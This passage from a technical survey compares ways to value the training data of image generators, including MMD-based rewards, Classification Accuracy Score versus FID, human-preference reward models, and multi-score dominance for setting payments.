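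*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) criticises such methods for making restrictive assumptions about the vendors' distributions, and instead calculates the probability that each vendor is the source of the buyer's data. *KAIROS* (2025) notes that LAVA, which uses optimal transport instead of a kernel, is poor at finding wrong labels and requires computation that grows with the square of the number of images.

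Tay, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards*, use a similar distance to divide rewards. Several parties pool their data to train a generator and receive generated data instead of money. The value of a dataset is a constant minus its squared MMD to a reference that contains the pooled data and the generated data. From the parties' Shapley values $\phi_i$, the method sets the target reward

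$$r_i=\max\left\{v_i,\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho}v^*\right\}$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the party's own data and $v^*$ is the largest reward. With $\rho=1$, rewards above the minimum $v_i$ are proportional to Shapley values, and a smaller $\rho$ makes them more equal. Each party then receives generated data until its collection, including its own data, reaches the value $r_i$. Contributions and rewards have the same unit, so nobody has to convert points into dollars.

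This doesn't guarantee that a party with twice the reward benefits twice as much. When Tay and colleagues trained classifiers on the parties' enlarged collections, the correlation between accuracy and Shapley value ranged from 0.17 to 0.84 across six tests, each with only five parties.

They use a biased estimate of the squared MMD because its bias shrinks as a dataset grows, which gives larger datasets some extra value. But this extra amount depends on the kernel, not on how much a generator benefits from more images. Adding data can also lower a dataset's value. In their experiments, only about 76% of the added synthetic data points raised it.

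Distances to a target involve no retraining noise and apply the same standard to everyone. Their main weakness is that they ignore how the generator learns. General photographs may teach it about light and texture even if the buyer wants only portraits, but a distance to a set of portraits would penalize them. A global distance can also miss what matters for a particular task. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) addresses this by comparing images within groups and adding a penalty for differences in composition, such as the number and size of the objects. The resulting score is meant to predict how well an object detector will perform after training on the data.

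### Accuracy at a stated task

If a buyer wants generated images for a task, the most direct measure of their usefulness is success at that task. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested generators this way in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class and trained a standard classifier on the generated images. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs is the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS).

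| Training images for the classifier | Size | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 128 pixels | 68.82% | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep (a GAN) | 128 pixels | 40.64% | 4.22 |
| HAM (an autoregressive model) | 128 pixels | 54.05% | 46.05 |
| Real photographs | 256 pixels | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 pixels | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 (a variational autoencoder) | 256 pixels | 54.83% | 38.05 |

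At both sizes, BigGAN-deep had a far better FID than its competitor, but the classifier learned much more from the competitor's images. The classes that failed were also easy to identify. For example, a classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images recognised none of the real balloons or spatulas.

FID was also misleading for images that VQ-VAE-2 had compressed and reconstructed. These images looked nearly identical to the originals and gave an accuracy of 69.90%, but their FID (8.69) was worse than that of one BigGAN-deep setting (7.42), which gave an accuracy of 39.07%.

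The disagreement is less clear within a single generator. Ravuri and Vinyals varied BigGAN-deep's truncation, a setting that trades variety for clearer pictures, and reported a correlation of only 0.16 between accuracy and FID. That weak correlation depends on one of the eight settings, 2.0, which gives the most varied images. Without it, the correlation in their table is about −0.88, meaning that lower FID went with higher accuracy. Both measures improved as truncation rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

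CAS has a clear unit: one point is one more real photograph in every hundred classified correctly. In 2019, calculating it took about ten hours and cost \$15, or took 45 minutes and cost \$85. Two ways of training the classifier gave accuracies within 0.4 points of each other, so classifier training seems to add little noise, but retraining the generator still adds some.

CAS has limited use as a utility function for datasets. A buyer who only wants a classifier is usually better off training it on the original photographs, which gave much better accuracy here. CAS makes more sense if the buyer can't share the originals and has to supply generated images instead. Such a buyer would also need to test for copying, because a generator that copied its training images would get an excellent score.

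The value of a generator's training data also depends on whether the buyer will use the generated images alone or alongside real photographs. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real ones, the least varied BigGAN-deep images helped most, raising top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 points. The same images had given the worst results when they replaced the real ones.

### Whether a lower FID predicts usefulness

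More recent studies give mixed results. *CheXGenBench* (2025) compares generators of chest X-rays and finds that their rank by FID correlates with their rank by usefulness for classification and segmentation (outlining parts of an image), with correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. But several generators with worse FIDs tied for first in classification. *Efficacy of Image Similarity as a Metric* (2025) also finds that generated retinal images with lower FIDs generally help segmentation more, but the benefit shrinks at the lowest FIDs, probably because the generator had memorised its small training set. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) describes FID as a useful guide when generated data are already close to the target.

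In other cases FID ranks training sets in the wrong order. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports that adding generated images to real land-cover images worsened FID from 2.1 to 21.3 but raised the segmentation score from 76.5 to 77.6. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gave generated training images an artistic style, which worsened their FID, but the classifiers trained on them were most accurate and most robust at settings other than the one with the lowest FID.

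Wrong labels are a particular concern for someone buying data, but a buyer who relied on FID could easily miss them. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong. Its FID rose only from 3.49 to 3.62, although its images matched the requested classes much less often.

The same can happen when generated data is used for statistical analysis. In *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026), a neural network's pictures of clothing had a better FID than those of a simple Gaussian model (72 against 192, where lower is better). But using the network's data reversed the signs of some regression results, while using the Gaussian model's data did not.

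These studies suggest that FID can separate clearly better generators from clearly worse ones on similar images. They give little reason to think that an FID gap of one or two points predicts usefulness, and none of them tests this by changing only the generator's training data.

### Human preference and reward models

If the buyer sells pictures for people to look at, human preference is a more suitable utility than accuracy. The buyer can train a generator on each dataset, give all the generators the same prompts, and ask people which pictures they prefer. The share of comparisons a generator wins against a fixed competitor is easy to understand, but collecting the votes is expensive. Stein and colleagues (2023) used about 5,000 responses per generator. At that rate, scoring the seven generators needed for three archives would take about 35,000 responses, and scoring generators for 100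 random groups from a larger set of contributors would take about 500,000.

Reward models such as PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward replace most of this work with a network that predicts human preference. Many such models learn from pairs of pictures and convert a difference in reward $\Delta$ into a probability of winning:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

On this scale, a reward difference of 1 means winning 73% of comparisons, and a difference of 2 means winning 88%. Differences in reward can therefore be read as chances of winning, although the second point adds less to that chance than the first.

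Lu and colleagues value painters' contributions by the aesthetic quality of the generated pictures. They argue that methods based on the training loss can miss such qualities because training doesn't optimise them directly. An average of per-image rewards is also easier to approximate without retraining than FID. Their bound on the approximation error holds for any such average, provided the reward changes smoothly with the image's features, but holds only locally for FID.

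An average reward ignores variety, so an archive that teaches the generator one popular style could have higher utility than an archive of many subjects. Human preference can also be a poor guide to other uses. In the land-cover study, people rated one dataset as more realistic than another (3.42 against 3.09 out of 5), but it had a lower segmentation score (58.3 against 66.2).

### Several scores without a total

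A buyer with more than one purpose can report several scores separately. *CADMA* (2026) argues for this because FID and CMMD each combine fidelity and diversity in a single score. *Beyond Realism* (2026) proposes a protocol with four results: how well a model performs when trained only on generated data, how much adding generated data to real data helps compared with adding the same amount of real data, whether a classifier can distinguish generated data from real data, and how closely the two mix within each class.

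Separate scores can still settle some comparisons. One dataset dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The same rule works for generators, as the 256-pixel results of Ravuri and Vinyals show. They tested VQ-VAE-2 and eight settings of BigGAN-deep, and these three are the only ones that no other dominates on both accuracy and FID:

| Generator | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
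|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.07% | 7.42 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.83% | 38.05 |

The other six are poor choices for anyone who cares only about these two scores, whatever weight they give to each. Replacing FID with its logarithm wouldn't change the list, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so the premise about scale is unnecessary. But if two datasets are almost tied on one score, retraining noise can change whether one dominates the other, so the buyer should require differences larger than the noise.

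Dominance ranks fewer pairs of datasets as the number of scores grows. If the scores were independent and had no ties, the chance that one of two datasets dominates the other would be 50% with two scores but only 3% with six. Real scores are usually correlated, though sometimes less than their names suggest. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) compares 27 ways of generating CT scans and 24 ways of generating chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the rank correlation between FIDs from two different feature extractors was only 0.45. For the CT scans, FID and precision had almost no rank correlation when both used features from a medical network.

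This partial order isn't enough to set a payment. Suppose that archive A accounts for 70% of the gain in accuracy and 40% of the gain in human preference, and archive B accounts for the rest, so neither dominates. If the buyer puts half of a \$10,000 budget towards each score, A gets \$5,500. Other splits give A anywhere from \$4,000 to \$7,000, and the scores don't determine which split to use.

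A single payment also doesn't show which qualities earned it. An archive of rare objects and an archive of beautiful pictures could get the same amount, although a buyer who later needs only one of these qualities would value them very differently. Keeping a separate budget for each score preserves that information, but choosing the budget sizes still means choosing the weights.
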